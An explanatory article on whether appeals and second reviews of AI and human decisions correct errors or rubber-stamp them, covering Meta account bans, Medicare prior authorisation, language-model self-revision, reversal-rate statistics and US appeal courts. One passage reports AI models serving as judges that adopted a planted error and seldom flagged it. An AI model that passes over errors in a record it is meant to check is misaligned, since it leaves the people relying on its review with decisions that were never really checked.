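# Do appeals and second reviews of AI decisions correct errors or rubber-stamp them?

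## What is a second review, and when does it add information?

A second review is any later examination of a decision that can either affirm it or overturn it and put another in its place. An appeal to a higher court is a familiar example. Organisations that let AI systems make or prepare decisions often add a second review to guard against the system's mistakes. AI developers also build second reviews into their systems, by having a model check its own answer or another model's. The first verdict is the decision or answer under review. A second review can correct a first verdict that was wrong, but it can also repeat the mistake or replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

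Second reviews take several forms, and some are automated. In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion because she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business through the accounts, which had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and an automated process refused the appeal a week later, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times. The reply included the sentence "You cannot request another review of this decision."

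In other systems, a person checks the AI's decision. Since January 2026, a pilot programme called WISeR has required advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six US states. It applies to patients with traditional Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Private companies handle the requests and may use AI tools. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to examine every refusal and confirm that the request fails Medicare's coverage criteria.

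A model can also review its own answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave language models a task, then presented the same task with the model's answer and asked the model to keep or revise it. In a judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or another model reads the arguments and decides. The first verdict in a debate may be the answer that one debater defends, or the judge's own view before the arguments begin.

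The reversal rate is the share of reviewed verdicts that the reviewer overturns, and the affirmance rate is the share the reviewer upholds. A high affirmance rate does not prove that the reviews are bad, because most of the first verdicts may have been right. A rubber stamp is a review that upholds the first verdict whether or not it was right. For example, a clinician might sign every refusal without opening the file, or a program might run the same test on the same post a second time. Entrenchment occurs when a review leaves an error in place and raises confidence in it. For example, a patient who hears that a clinician has confirmed the refusal may drop a valid claim.

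### The file, the reviewer and the trigger

Some reviewers work from the same record as the first decision-maker, and others receive new evidence. Tao and colleagues used the same record, giving the second pass only the original task and an earlier answer, so any change in accuracy had to come from revising.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, considered new evidence in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The journalist told the Board that the account holder had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. The Board treated her statement as evidence that the threats were credible, but noted that Meta may not have had those details when it should have removed the posts.

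The reviewer may be the original decision-maker or somebody else. Meta itself reviewed the account twice before the Board saw the case, each time because the journalist had complained to employees she knew. After the first complaint, Meta removed a post that attacked her with a sexual insult. On the second review, it identified the bullseye posts as threats, which it had missed the first time, and disabled the account.

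A new reviewer is not necessarily independent. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, by Lars Hanson, reports a Government Accountability Office finding that a contractor's pay in WISeR depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. The contractor therefore gains when its refusals stand. To offset this incentive, CMS takes away the contractor's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

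WISeR also combines automatic review with review on request. A clinician checks every refusal without anyone having to ask. This rule doesn't cover approvals, so a mistaken approval passes without the check. A doctor or supplier can also resubmit a refused request, and CMS sets no limit on the number of attempts. A resubmission gives the reviewer new evidence if it includes records that the earlier request lacked.

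Review on request happens only when someone chooses to ask for it and can reach a reviewer. Who chooses to ask also affects what any reversal rate can mean. In The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), Jasmine Ault of Toronto describes losing a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. She could reach only Meta's AI chatbots, which did not resolve the matter. Meta's official channel had not given some users in the United States a second review, but the company restored their accounts after the New York Times drew its attention to them.

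### The break-even condition

Suppose that a share *p* of first verdicts are right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) sorts what a revision can do into four outcomes: a right answer stays right, a right answer becomes wrong, a wrong answer becomes right, or a wrong answer stays wrong. Accuracy moves only when an answer crosses from one side to the other, so two rates are enough to describe the effect of a review on accuracy:

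- the correction rate *d*, the share of wrong first verdicts that the review turns into right ones;
- the damage rate *h*, the share of right first verdicts that it turns into wrong ones.

Wrong first verdicts make up 1 − *p* of the total, so the review adds (1 − *p*)*d* to accuracy. Right ones make up *p*, so it takes away *ph*. Hence

accuracy after review = *p* + (1 − *p*)*d* − *ph*.

The review helps only if (1 − *p*)*d* is larger than *ph*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*h* gives the break-even condition:

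*d*/*h* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

(If *h* is zero, any correction is a gain.) The right-hand side is the odds that a first verdict is right. At *p* = 0.9, the reviewer sees nine right verdicts for every wrong one, so the correction rate must be more than nine times the damage rate for the review to reduce errors.

Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* and points out how steeply the threshold rises. Because *d* cannot exceed 100%, a high enough damage rate makes a net gain impossible, even for a reviewer who catches every error.

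| Share of first verdicts that are right | *d* must exceed *h* by a factor of more than | Damage rate at which even perfect correction only breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

The more accurate the first decisions are, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on them. Constantin reports that Meta's spokesman told the New York Times the company's new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff. If a system that was right 90% of the time made 13% fewer mistakes, its accuracy would rise to 91.3%, and the factor needed to break even would rise from 9 to about 10.5. A reviewer who had been just breaking even would now lower accuracy without working any differently.

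For yes-or-no verdicts there is a simpler way to put the condition. Overturning a wrong "no" always produces a right "yes", so the review helps if more than half of the verdicts it overturns were wrong. (With more than two possible answers this fails, because a reviewer can swap one wrong answer for another.)

If 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts are right, a reviewer who overturns 100 at random will on average overturn 90 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones, leaving 900 − 90 + 10 = 820 right. A skilled reviewer who also overturns 100, but picks 80 wrong verdicts and 20 right ones, leaves 900 − 20 + 80 = 960 right. A reviewer who affirms everything leaves 900 right.

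| Reviewer | Verdicts overturned | Wrong ones among them | *d* | *h* | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 820 |
| Skilled | 100 | 80 | 80% | 2.2% | 960 |
| Affirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 900 |

The random reviewer and the skilled one both affirm 90% of decisions, so the affirmance rate alone does not show whether a review removed a net 60 errors or added a net 80.

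Reitich's own experiment shows how much the correction and damage rates can change depending on which model helps which. One small language model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after being shown another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 got 419 right on its own. With Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors but spoiled 114 of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Its correction rate was about one and a half times its damage rate, but at that starting accuracy it needed to be more than five times as high for accuracy to improve. When the models swapped roles, Mistral started with 173 right answers, corrected 263 errors and spoiled 10 right answers, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Reitich concludes that the two rates describe a particular arrangement on a particular set of tasks, and are not fixed properties of a model.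 The same caution seems sensible for human reviewers.

### Information, and what people do with it

A reviewer can know something useful and still lower accuracy, so it is worth separating what a review adds from what happens to the verdict afterwards. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, offers a way to do this. Write *T* for the truth, *F* for the first verdict and *S* for the second. The information that the review adds is

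*I*(*T*; *S* | *F*) = *H*(*T* | *F*) − *H*(*T* | *F*, *S*),

where *H* is uncertainty in bits, one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In words: take the doubt about the truth that remains once the first verdict is known, and subtract the doubt that remains once both are known. If the difference is above zero, the second verdict has added information.

A rubber stamp adds no information because anyone who knows the first verdict can predict the second. The random reviewer also adds none, because the verdicts that reviewer overturns are wrong 10% of the time, the same rate as the verdicts left alone. The skilled reviewer adds information because the verdicts this reviewer overturns had an 80% chance of being wrong, compared with 2.2% for those affirmed. If errors and reversals are equally common among "yes" and "no" verdicts, the skilled review reduces uncertainty about the correct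 verdict from 0.47 bits per case to 0.21.

If a reviewer overturns 100 verdicts of which 30 were wrong, an overturned verdict was three times as likely to be wrong as an average one, so the reversals are informative. Yet accepting them all would correct 30 verdicts and spoil 70, reducing the number right from 900 to 860 out of 1,000. Under the same assumption about "yes" and "no" verdicts, a review adds information whenever *d* and *h* differ, but accepting its reversals improves accuracy only past the break-even point. At *p* = 0.9, when the correction rate is between one and nine times the damage rate, the reversals help identify likely errors, but accepting them all lowers accuracy. The sensible course is then to pass the overturned cases to someone better placed to decide them.

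A second review can add information without new evidence. The first decision-maker can miss an answer that is in the file, just as people get arithmetic problems wrong even though the text of the problem determines the solution. The formula compares the second verdict only with the first verdict, not with everything in the file, so by this measure a reviewer who reasons better from the same file adds information.

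Tao and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which takes the task itself as known along with the earlier answer. They argue that a model rereading an answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the right one without outside information. They treat this as a prediction to test on models, which is better than reading it as a theorem. A theorem would imply that no reviewer could add anything on a mathematical question, because the question already fixes its answer. Yet the human participants in their experiment did improve when shown only the task and an earlier answer, raising their average accuracy on a four-choice test of mathematical reasoning from 83% to 88%.

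Their measurements also need careful interpretation. They estimate the gain over ten runs, using the change in the probability a model gives to the right answer, and acknowledge that this adds no evidence beyond the accuracy scores. Unlike the quantity in the formula, their estimate can be negative, which means that the answers moved away from the truth.

A second reviewer who reasons no better than the first decision-maker can still help by making different mistakes. Suppose each is right 90% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the second reviewer does not know the first verdict, which might otherwise sway them. Out of 1,000 cases, both will be right on 810 and both wrong on 10. They will disagree on the other 180, and each will be right in half of those. Replacing every first verdict with the second would not improve accuracy, since 900 would still be right. But they are right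 in 98.8% of the 820 cases where they agree, and the 180 disagreements contain 90 of the first decision-maker's 100 errors, so a third review could concentrate on the disagreements.

The same figures can be used to measure entrenchment. A rubber stamp agrees with all 1,000 first verdicts, including the 100 that are wrong. Anyone who mistakes that agreement for an independent reviewer's will put the chance of error at about 1.2% when it is 10%. Reviewers with the same training or blind spots fall somewhere between independence and rubber-stamping, because they tend to be wrong on the same cases. The more correlated their errors are, the less information a second opinion adds.

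*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) provides some evidence that using a different reviewer helps. It tests pipelines in which one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises rejected answers. When the model reviewed itself, it caught the most errors but made no significant gain in accuracy, partly because it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right. A reviewer from another family of models caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. This could be because the reviewer makes different mistakes from the answering model or because it is more capable, and the paper's title suggests capability.

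Even a small amount of new evidence can help. In one version of their test, Tao and colleagues told each model only whether its first answer was right, and all five models did better than when they revised unaided.

### Purposes besides accuracy

People also want a second review for reasons that *d* and *h* do not capture. In the Instagram case, the Oversight Board affirmed the ban, so its ruling corrected no error in the outcome, but the Board also used the case to examine how Meta bans people in general. It was concerned about consistency because Meta had no clear framework for banning an account over a single grave violation, and it warned that reviewers could reach unjustifiably different outcomes on the same facts. The Board also wants companies to give users reasons, including which rule they broke and what part automation played, and it found two Meta help pages that contradicted each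 other on whether a 30-day restriction follows five strikes or ten. The more than 750 public comments raised concerns about legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected can accept the process as fair. Many came from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or who believed that no human had looked at their appeal. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the ban was fully justified and that the case still exposed systematic unfairness in how Meta disables accounts. A review can also inform later decisions. The Board set out principles for the whole industry and expects to make formal recommendations when it rules on further account cases.

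## What can a reversal rate tell us?

The reversal rate can be far from the share of all decisions that are wrong. In most appeal systems, reviewers see only the decisions that somebody contests, which are not a random sample. Reviewing every decision avoids this selection effect.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions are wrong, and people appeal half of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. That makes 50 + 45 = 95 appeals. A perfect reviewer overturns the 50 wrong decisions and upholds the other 45, so the reversal rate is 53%, although only 10% of the original decisions were wrong. The other 50 errors remain because nobody appealed them.

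Changing who appeals, or how the reviewer decides, gives very different results:

| Who appeals | Reviewer | Appeals | Overturned | Reversal rate | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the wrong, 5% of the right | Perfect | 95 | 50 | 53% | 950 |
| Half of the wrong, 5% of the right | Tosses a coin | 95 | 47.5 on average | 50% | 902.5 on average |
| Everyone | Perfect | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
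| Half of the wrong, 5% of the right | Overturns only glaring errors, 10 of the 50 | 95 | 10 | 11% | 910 |

The reviewer who tosses a coin has almost the same reversal rate as the perfect reviewer, but overturns nearly as many correct decisions as wrong ones. When everyone appeals, the perfect reviewer's rate drops to 10%, while the number of errors corrected doubles. A very deferential reviewer has about the same low rate but leaves 90 errors uncorrected.

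In general, let *w* be the share of wrong verdicts that people appeal and *r* the share of right ones. Keep *p*, *d* and *h* as before, but measure *d* and *h* on the appealed cases only. Then for yes-or-no verdicts

reversal rate = [(1 − *p*)*wd* + *prh*] / [(1 − *p*)*w* + *pr*].

A published reversal rate therefore depends on five quantities, and outsiders usually know none of them. The standard of review sets how far a reviewer must defer to the first decision-maker, and more deference generally lowers both *d* and *h*.

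The reversal rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose the perfect reviewer rejects 19 of the 95 appeals unread because they arrived late, 10 of them against wrong decisions and 9 against right ones. The reviewer then overturns 40 verdicts, which is 4% of all decisions, 42% of the appeals filed and 53% of the appeals examined on their merits. A company could quote the 4% as a sign of accuracy and a critic could quote the 53% as a sign of inaccuracy, but neither is the error rate. Default decisions can also raise the rate per appeal without anyone judging the merits, because the complainant wins when the platform does not supply the disputed content.

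Over two years, people contested about 165 million content-moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms overturned about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures cited in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026). The 30% covers only contested decisions, so it does not show what share of all moderation decisions were wrong.

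### Shavell's model: why errors might attract appeals

There is reason to hope that people mostly appeal wrong decisions. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) assumes that litigants have information about whether a tribunal made a mistake. Letting the loser decide whether to appeal uses that information, and it costs less than having a higher tribunal review every case.

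In its simplest form, the argument needs four conditions:

1. The loser knows whether the verdict was wrong.
2. The reviewer overturns wrong verdicts more often than right ones, so an appeal against a wrong verdict has a higher expected return.
3. The cost of appealing lies between the two returns.
4. Stakes and costs are similar enough across people for one price to sort them all.

Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, puts the third condition as *R*c > *c* > *R*n, where *R*c is the return on an appeal if the first verdict was wrong, *R*n is the return if it was right, and *c* is the cost of appealing. Suppose winning is worth $1,000 and the reviewer overturns 80% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones. The expected return on an appeal is $800 if the verdict was wrong and $100 if it was right. If an appeal costs $300, only the wrongly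 judged will appeal. If it costs $20, every loser will appeal, but adding a $200 fee would deter those whose verdicts were right. If it costs $1,500, nobody will appeal, but a $1,000 subsidy would lead the wrongly judged to do so.

If this sorting worked perfectly, the reversal rate would equal *d*. It would be 80% whether 1% or 30% of first verdicts were wrong, so it would measure the reviewer's performance but not the accuracy of the first decisions. If the reviewer is a rubber stamp, wrong and right verdicts have the same chance of reversal, so no fee or subsidy can sort people with wrong verdicts from people with right ones.

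Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* questions Shavell's assumption that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial. If people appeal only wrong verdicts, a judge could treat the appeal itself as proof of error and reverse without reviewing the case. But appeals against correct verdicts would then succeed too, so people would start to bring them, and an appeal would no longer be proof of error. In his reply, Shavell says that judges do not reason this way. The civil procedure teachers he asked thought it would be unseemly, and perhaps reversible error, for a judge to cite the existence of an appeal as a reason to reverse.

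The conditions seem least likely to hold when AI makes decisions on a mass scale. Users who do not know why a platform banned them can hardly tell whether it applied its rules correctly. When an appeal takes one click, even a small chance of success makes it worthwhile, so people with very weak cases appeal too. Other people give up because they are ill, busy or convinced that nobody will read the appeal, and any errors in their cases never enter the statistics. Shavell's 1995 article treats imperfect information and differences among litigants as extensions of the basic model.

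Few appeals, or few reversals, can also mean that review is working well. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell argues that the threat of appeal leads adjudicators to make better decisions, and that it costs little when they can anticipate appeals and prevent them by how they decide. But a decision-maker who expects somebody else to catch mistakes may take less care. We can't tell from the number of appeals alone whether first decisions are careful or users are discouraged from appealing.

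### Priest and Klein: why contested cases are often close

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model of which legal disputes go to trial and which settle. Klerman and Lee (2025) explain it in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff should win every case on one side of a cut-off and lose every case on the other. Both parties know the cut-off, but each estimates the case's position with some random error.

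Suppose the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the cut-off and the defendant's falls one standard deviation (a typical error) to the side where the plaintiff loses. The plaintiff then puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates were two standard deviations further to that side, the chances would be 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points. The same misjudgement of the facts therefore causes a serious disagreement only when the case is close.

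The parties go to trial if the difference between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the money at stake, exceeds what they would jointly save by settling. With $100,000 at stake and a joint saving of $20,000, their estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points. Differences that large are more likely in close cases, so trials tend to cluster around the cut-off between winning and losing, while lopsided cases settle. When the clustering is tight, plaintiffs win about half of trials, regardless of what share of all disputes they deserved to win.

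The model is about trials, but the same reasoning applies to any review where the parties can drop or concede a case. If a platform restores the accounts it obviously banned by mistake, and users with hopeless cases do not appeal, only the doubtful cases reach the reviewer. A system that errs in 1% of its decisions and one that errs in 30% could then both have a reversal rate near 50%.

The 50% figure is the best-known part of the theory but has held up less well than the rest. Klerman and Lee proved in 2016 that the win rate approaches 50% as the parties' predictions become perfect, provided they have equal stakes. Real litigation is far from that limit. Priest and Klein thought about 99% of US cases settled, but later research suggests about two-thirds do. In models where one side knows more than the other, the better-informed side tends to win more often, and Shavell showed that any win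 rate is possible.

The evidence for selection itself is stronger. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts read the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Trials resolved 10% of the claims that involved a medical error and 23% of those that did not. If half of all claims had involved an error, about 30% of the tried ones would have. Criminal prosecutions in thirteenth-century England showed the opposite pattern. For a time judges took jury verdicts even where the parties had settled, and juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones. A study of New York contingent-fee cases found little or no selection. Selection can therefore raise or lower the rate observed in tried cases, and there is no standard correction for it.

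In *The Futility of Appeal*, Guthrie and George (2005) also consider selection as one possible explanation for why US courts of appeals almost always affirm while the Supreme Court typically reverses.

Priest and Klein concluded that we can't infer anything from win rates about the legal standard or the people applying it. Klerman and Lee think this goes too far, because differences in win rates between decision-makers or over time can still be informative. If an agency's reversal rate doubles just after it installs a new model, and the same sorts of people appeal under the same rules, it is reasonable to suspect that the new model caused the increase.

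### Reversals as a minimum

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, point out that a count of reversals also gives a minimum for the number of errors, because each genuine reversal identifies one wrong decision. In their invented example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal, so at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong by the platform's own standard. If the platform had promised an error rate of no more than 3%, it missed its target, even if the people who appealed were not representative of everyone whose posts were removed.

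This method fails if too many of the reversals were mistakes. In the example, the platform could have met its target only if more than 36.2% of them were mistaken. The coin-tossing reviewer would exceed that, because on average 22.5 of the 47.5 verdicts they overturn, or about 47%, were right. The method also requires the second review to use the same evidence and standard as the first. Restoring a post because the user supplied new context, or as a goodwill gesture, does not show that the removal was wrong on the original evidence.

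A low number of reversals does not prove that the original decisions were accurate, because a platform can reduce it by granting fewer appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it does not define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that it did not overturn, and could then raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

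### Measuring errors without relying on appeals

An auditor can avoid the selection effect by sampling decisions at random, contested or not. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, did this for 15 of the largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. It sampled 250 refusals of advance approval and 250 refusals of payment from one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. HHS OIG found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample contained only refusals, so it can't be used to estimate how many approvals were wrong.

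Checking even a small sample of unchallenged decisions can put an upper bound on their error rate. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), legal experts reviewed 100 of a language model's rejections of candidate citations in French court decisions and found none that were wrong. If 3% of such rejections were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below about 3%.

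Testers can also slip in cases with known answers and count how the reviewer handles them. Cases with wrong first verdicts are used to measure *d*, and those with right ones to measure *h*. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) uses a similar method to test AI models acting as judges, planting an error in a lawyer's submission. The models adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). They openly corrected it in only 9% of rulings under the ordinary instructions, and in 25% when the instructions stated their duty to check. The low adoption rate doesn't prove that they checked the record, since they may have remembered the real case. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

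When the right answer is unknown, two people can review the same case without seeing the first verdict or each other's opinion. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 18% of cases, their average error rate is therefore at least 9%. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may misread a rule in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues suggest blind review for a sample of successful appeals, to estimate how many reversals were mistaken.

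If cases are assigned to reviewers at random, large differences in the reviewers' reversal rates must come from the reviewers themselves, although we still can't tell which of them is right. Cases can also be chosen at random to get a second review at all. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals from veterans who have been refused disability payments and other benefits, did this for years. It randomly picked 5–10% of draft decisions for an extra check by staff attorneys, who wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used data on nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. They found that the check had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed further or how often the court above remanded cases (sent them back for more work). Because the drafts were picked at random,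 differences between the cases are unlikely to explain this result.

The Board reported an accuracy rate of 91–95% during this period. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow, reports that when veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court remanded nearly three-quarters of them. Much of that contrast could be due to which decisions veterans chose to appeal. If they had appealed one in 20 of the cleared decisions, for example, the court would have remanded less than 4% of all cleared decisions. Selection is a weaker explanation for the lottery result. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme probably failed by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy figure on which the Board was judged.

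GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, shows a similar gap. In fiscal year 2022, attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals found errors in 144 of 1,779 randomly chosen drafts under its newer appeals procedure, or 8.1%. From 2019 to 2022, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims remanded all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans brought to it. Besides reviewing different samples, the attorneys count only errors that the Board calls "undebatable", while about three-quarters of the court's reasons for remand concern inadequate explanations. According to the Board, the court rarely reverses its decisions outright, so a remand does not show that the veteran should have won. GAO also found that the Board's judges may ignore the attorneys' memos about errors, and that the Board does not track whether judges correct the errors before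 the decisions go out.

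## Do appeal courts correct errors or defer to the first decision?

The US federal courts of appeals affirm most of the decisions they review. Twelve regional courts hear appeals from federal trial courts and agencies. In the year to 30 September 2025, they reversed the original decision in 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Decisions in Cases Terminated on the Merits*. The rate was similar a decade earlier, at 8.6% in 2015 and between 6.7% and 8.7% in the four years before that, according to the same office's *Just the Facts* (2016).

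Reversal rates vary much more among individual courts. Stanzione reported for Bloomberg BNA that in 2015 the Tenth Circuit reversed 4.7% of appeals and the Seventh Circuit 18.3%. By 2025 the Seventh Circuit's rate had fallen to 8.2%. The D.C. Circuit had the highest rate that year, 36.1%. It reversed 153 of its 176 criminal appeals but 12.1% of the rest, so one category of case can largely determine a court's rate for the year.

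The national figure also depends on what the office counts. It treats an appeal affirmed in part and reversed in part as affirmed, and it does not count remands as reversals. Its denominator includes appeals that the courts dismissed and rulings on whether prisoners may appeal at all. Other choices give different rates for the same year (all three leave out proceedings that began in the appeal court):

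| Counted as overturned | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 36,989 appeals closed for any reason | 4.6% |
| Reversals | 21,710 appeals decided on the merits (the official rate) | 7.9% |
| Reversals and remands | 16,588 appeals affirmed, reversed or remanded | 11.8% |

Jon Newman, a judge on the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, counted two years of his court's decisions on appeals from district courts in *A Study of Appellate Reversals* (1992). Of 2,025 decisions, 491 (24%) changed the trial court's judgment in some way. The official rate for the same court and period was 12%, even with remands included. Newman could explain only some of the gap, partly by noting that he counted opinions while the official figures counted cases. Much of the rest would be explained if the official count at the time treated partial reversals as affirmances, since these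 made up 191 of his 491.

The US Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews. In the term that began in October 2024, it reversed 47 lower-court decisions and affirmed 16, a 74.6% reversal rate, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*. The average since 2007 is 71.4%. The Court chooses its cases, taking one only if four justices vote to hear it. The Texas Lawbook reports that the Texas Supreme Court, which also mostly hears petitions for review, reversed in 72.3% of the argued cases it decided in 2024–25.

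Ordinary appeals after state civil trials fall between these extremes. Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, analysed 8,038 trials in 46 large counties and the 549 concluded appeals from them. The appeal courts reversed 41.5% of the outcomes that defendants appealed and 21.5% of those that plaintiffs appealed. These rates are not directly comparable with the federal ones, because federal appeals include many cases that ended without a trial.

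### Standards of review

An appeal court does not normally decide the whole case again. How closely it looks depends on the type of question, and in the federal courts the person appealing must state which standard of review applies to each issue. There are three main standards:

- **Fresh review**, which lawyers call *de novo*, applies to questions of law, such as what a statute means. The appeal court owes the trial judge no deference.
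- **Clear error** applies to a judge's findings of fact, such as whether a driver was speeding. The appeal court overturns a finding only if it is firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake. It is not enough that the appeal judges would have decided differently.
- **Abuse of discretion** applies to many judgement calls made in running a case, such as whether to let a late witness testify. The appeal court steps in only if the choice was outside the range of reasonable ones.

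The usual argument for deferring on facts is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. The judge heard them hesitate or contradict themselves and sat through the whole case, while the appeal judges have only a written record, in which a lying witness may look consistent.

Suppose an appeal court reads the record on 100 disputed yes-or-no findings. It agrees with the trial judge on 60, leans the other way on 30, and is almost certain that the judge was wrong on 10. Under fresh review it would overturn 40 findings. Under the deferential clear-error standard it would overturn only 10, so the standard itself produces a 90% affirmance rate. Whether deference gives better results depends on the 30 findings where the court only leans the other way. If the trial judge was wrong on 18 of them, overturning them all would correct 18 errors and reverse 12 correct findings. If the judge noticed something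 that isn't in the transcript and was wrong on only 12, overturning them all would correct 12 errors and reverse 18 correct findings.

The argument for deference is weaker where the evidence consists of documents, which an appeal judge can read as well as the first judge could. It also gives little reason to defer to an AI system that decided from the same written file the reviewer has. The system might still deserve deference if it is more accurate than the reviewer, but someone would have to measure that.

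Newman's count fits the idea that deference protects findings of fact. Of the 491 decisions that changed a judgment, 153 depended on the meaning of a legal text or other document, most often a federal statute. Only seven rejected a finding of fact as clearly erroneous. This doesn't show that trial judges rarely get facts wrong, because lawyers who know the standard may not appeal on the facts, and a court that applies it will leave many doubtful findings in place.

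Newman also defends some leniency because it saves time. He thinks district judges should sometimes grant summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, when the case falls just short of the usual requirements. The loser often accepts a well-argued ruling, which saves a trial and an appeal. The Second Circuit set aside 58 such judgments in his two years, and he thought the time saved probably justified the extra reversals. Under this approach, some people lose without the trial the ordinary rules would have given them.

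### Competing explanations of the high affirmance rate

Guthrie and George draw on economics, political science and psychology to explain why the federal courts of appeals affirm so often. The economic explanation, selection, accounts well for the contrast with the Supreme Court, whose justices choose their cases and can decline to hear most rulings they think are right. Selection by litigants is harder to interpret. Heise and Wells (2016), in *Revisiting Eisenberg and Plaintiff Success*, extend Priest and Klein's 50% prediction to appeals, but even the broadest of the federal rates above, 11.8%, is far below 50%.

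One possible reason is that many people bring weak appeals because they have little to lose. In the year to September 2025, the federal courts reversed 11.5% of non-prisoner private civil appeals, but only 3.9% to 4.7% of appeals in prisoners' petitions. A company paying its lawyers by the hour has more reason to drop a hopeless appeal than a prisoner without a lawyer. The figures do not rule out that judges read prisoners' appeals less carefully.

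Appeal judges' attitudes towards whoever decided the case at trial are another possible explanation. Eisenberg and Heise found that appeal courts reversed 33.7% of jury verdicts and 27.5% of decisions by a judge sitting alone, and sided more often with defendants. They concluded that these attitudes help explain both patterns. For example, an appeal judge who suspects that juries favour injured plaintiffs will examine a plaintiff's win more closely.

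Eisenberg and Farber (2011), in *Why do Plaintiffs Lose Appeals?*, tested another explanation on federal trials. Suppose plaintiffs deserve to win 30 of 100 trials, and the trial court gets 10% of cases wrong whichever side deserves to win. Plaintiffs then win 34 trials, seven of them wrongly, and defendants win 66, three of them wrongly. If every loser appealed to a court that made no errors, it would reverse 21% of the plaintiffs' wins and 5% of the defendants' wins without favouring either side. Eisenberg and Farber found evidence that plaintiffs take to trial cases they should win less than half the time, as this explanation assumes, and evidence against the idea that trial courts favour plaintiffs. This weakens the case that federal appeal judges are biased, though state courts could differ. Even if appeal judges did prefer defendants, that would better explain which side wins appeals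 than why most appeals fail.

Institutional explanations concern a court's rules and working conditions, including the standards of review and the number of cases each judge must decide. The best evidence that working conditions matter comes from periods when the workload changed suddenly.

Two psychological biases could lead an unsure judge to affirm. Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are, and omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. The Supreme Court's record shows that judges can overcome any such bias, at least in cases they have chosen to hear. Court statistics can't show how strong these biases are, because a biased affirmance and a well-founded one look the same. Measuring their strength requires giving people the same case with and without a first verdict, as anchoring experiments do.

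### The immigration board's one-member reviews

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Department of Justice, reviews immigration judges' decisions on asylum and deportation. In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to quickly clear its backlog of about 56,000 cases. The next month, the Board extended a "streamlined" procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals, which made up most of its work. One member, instead of three, would now normally decide an appeal and could affirm the judge's decision without giving reasons.

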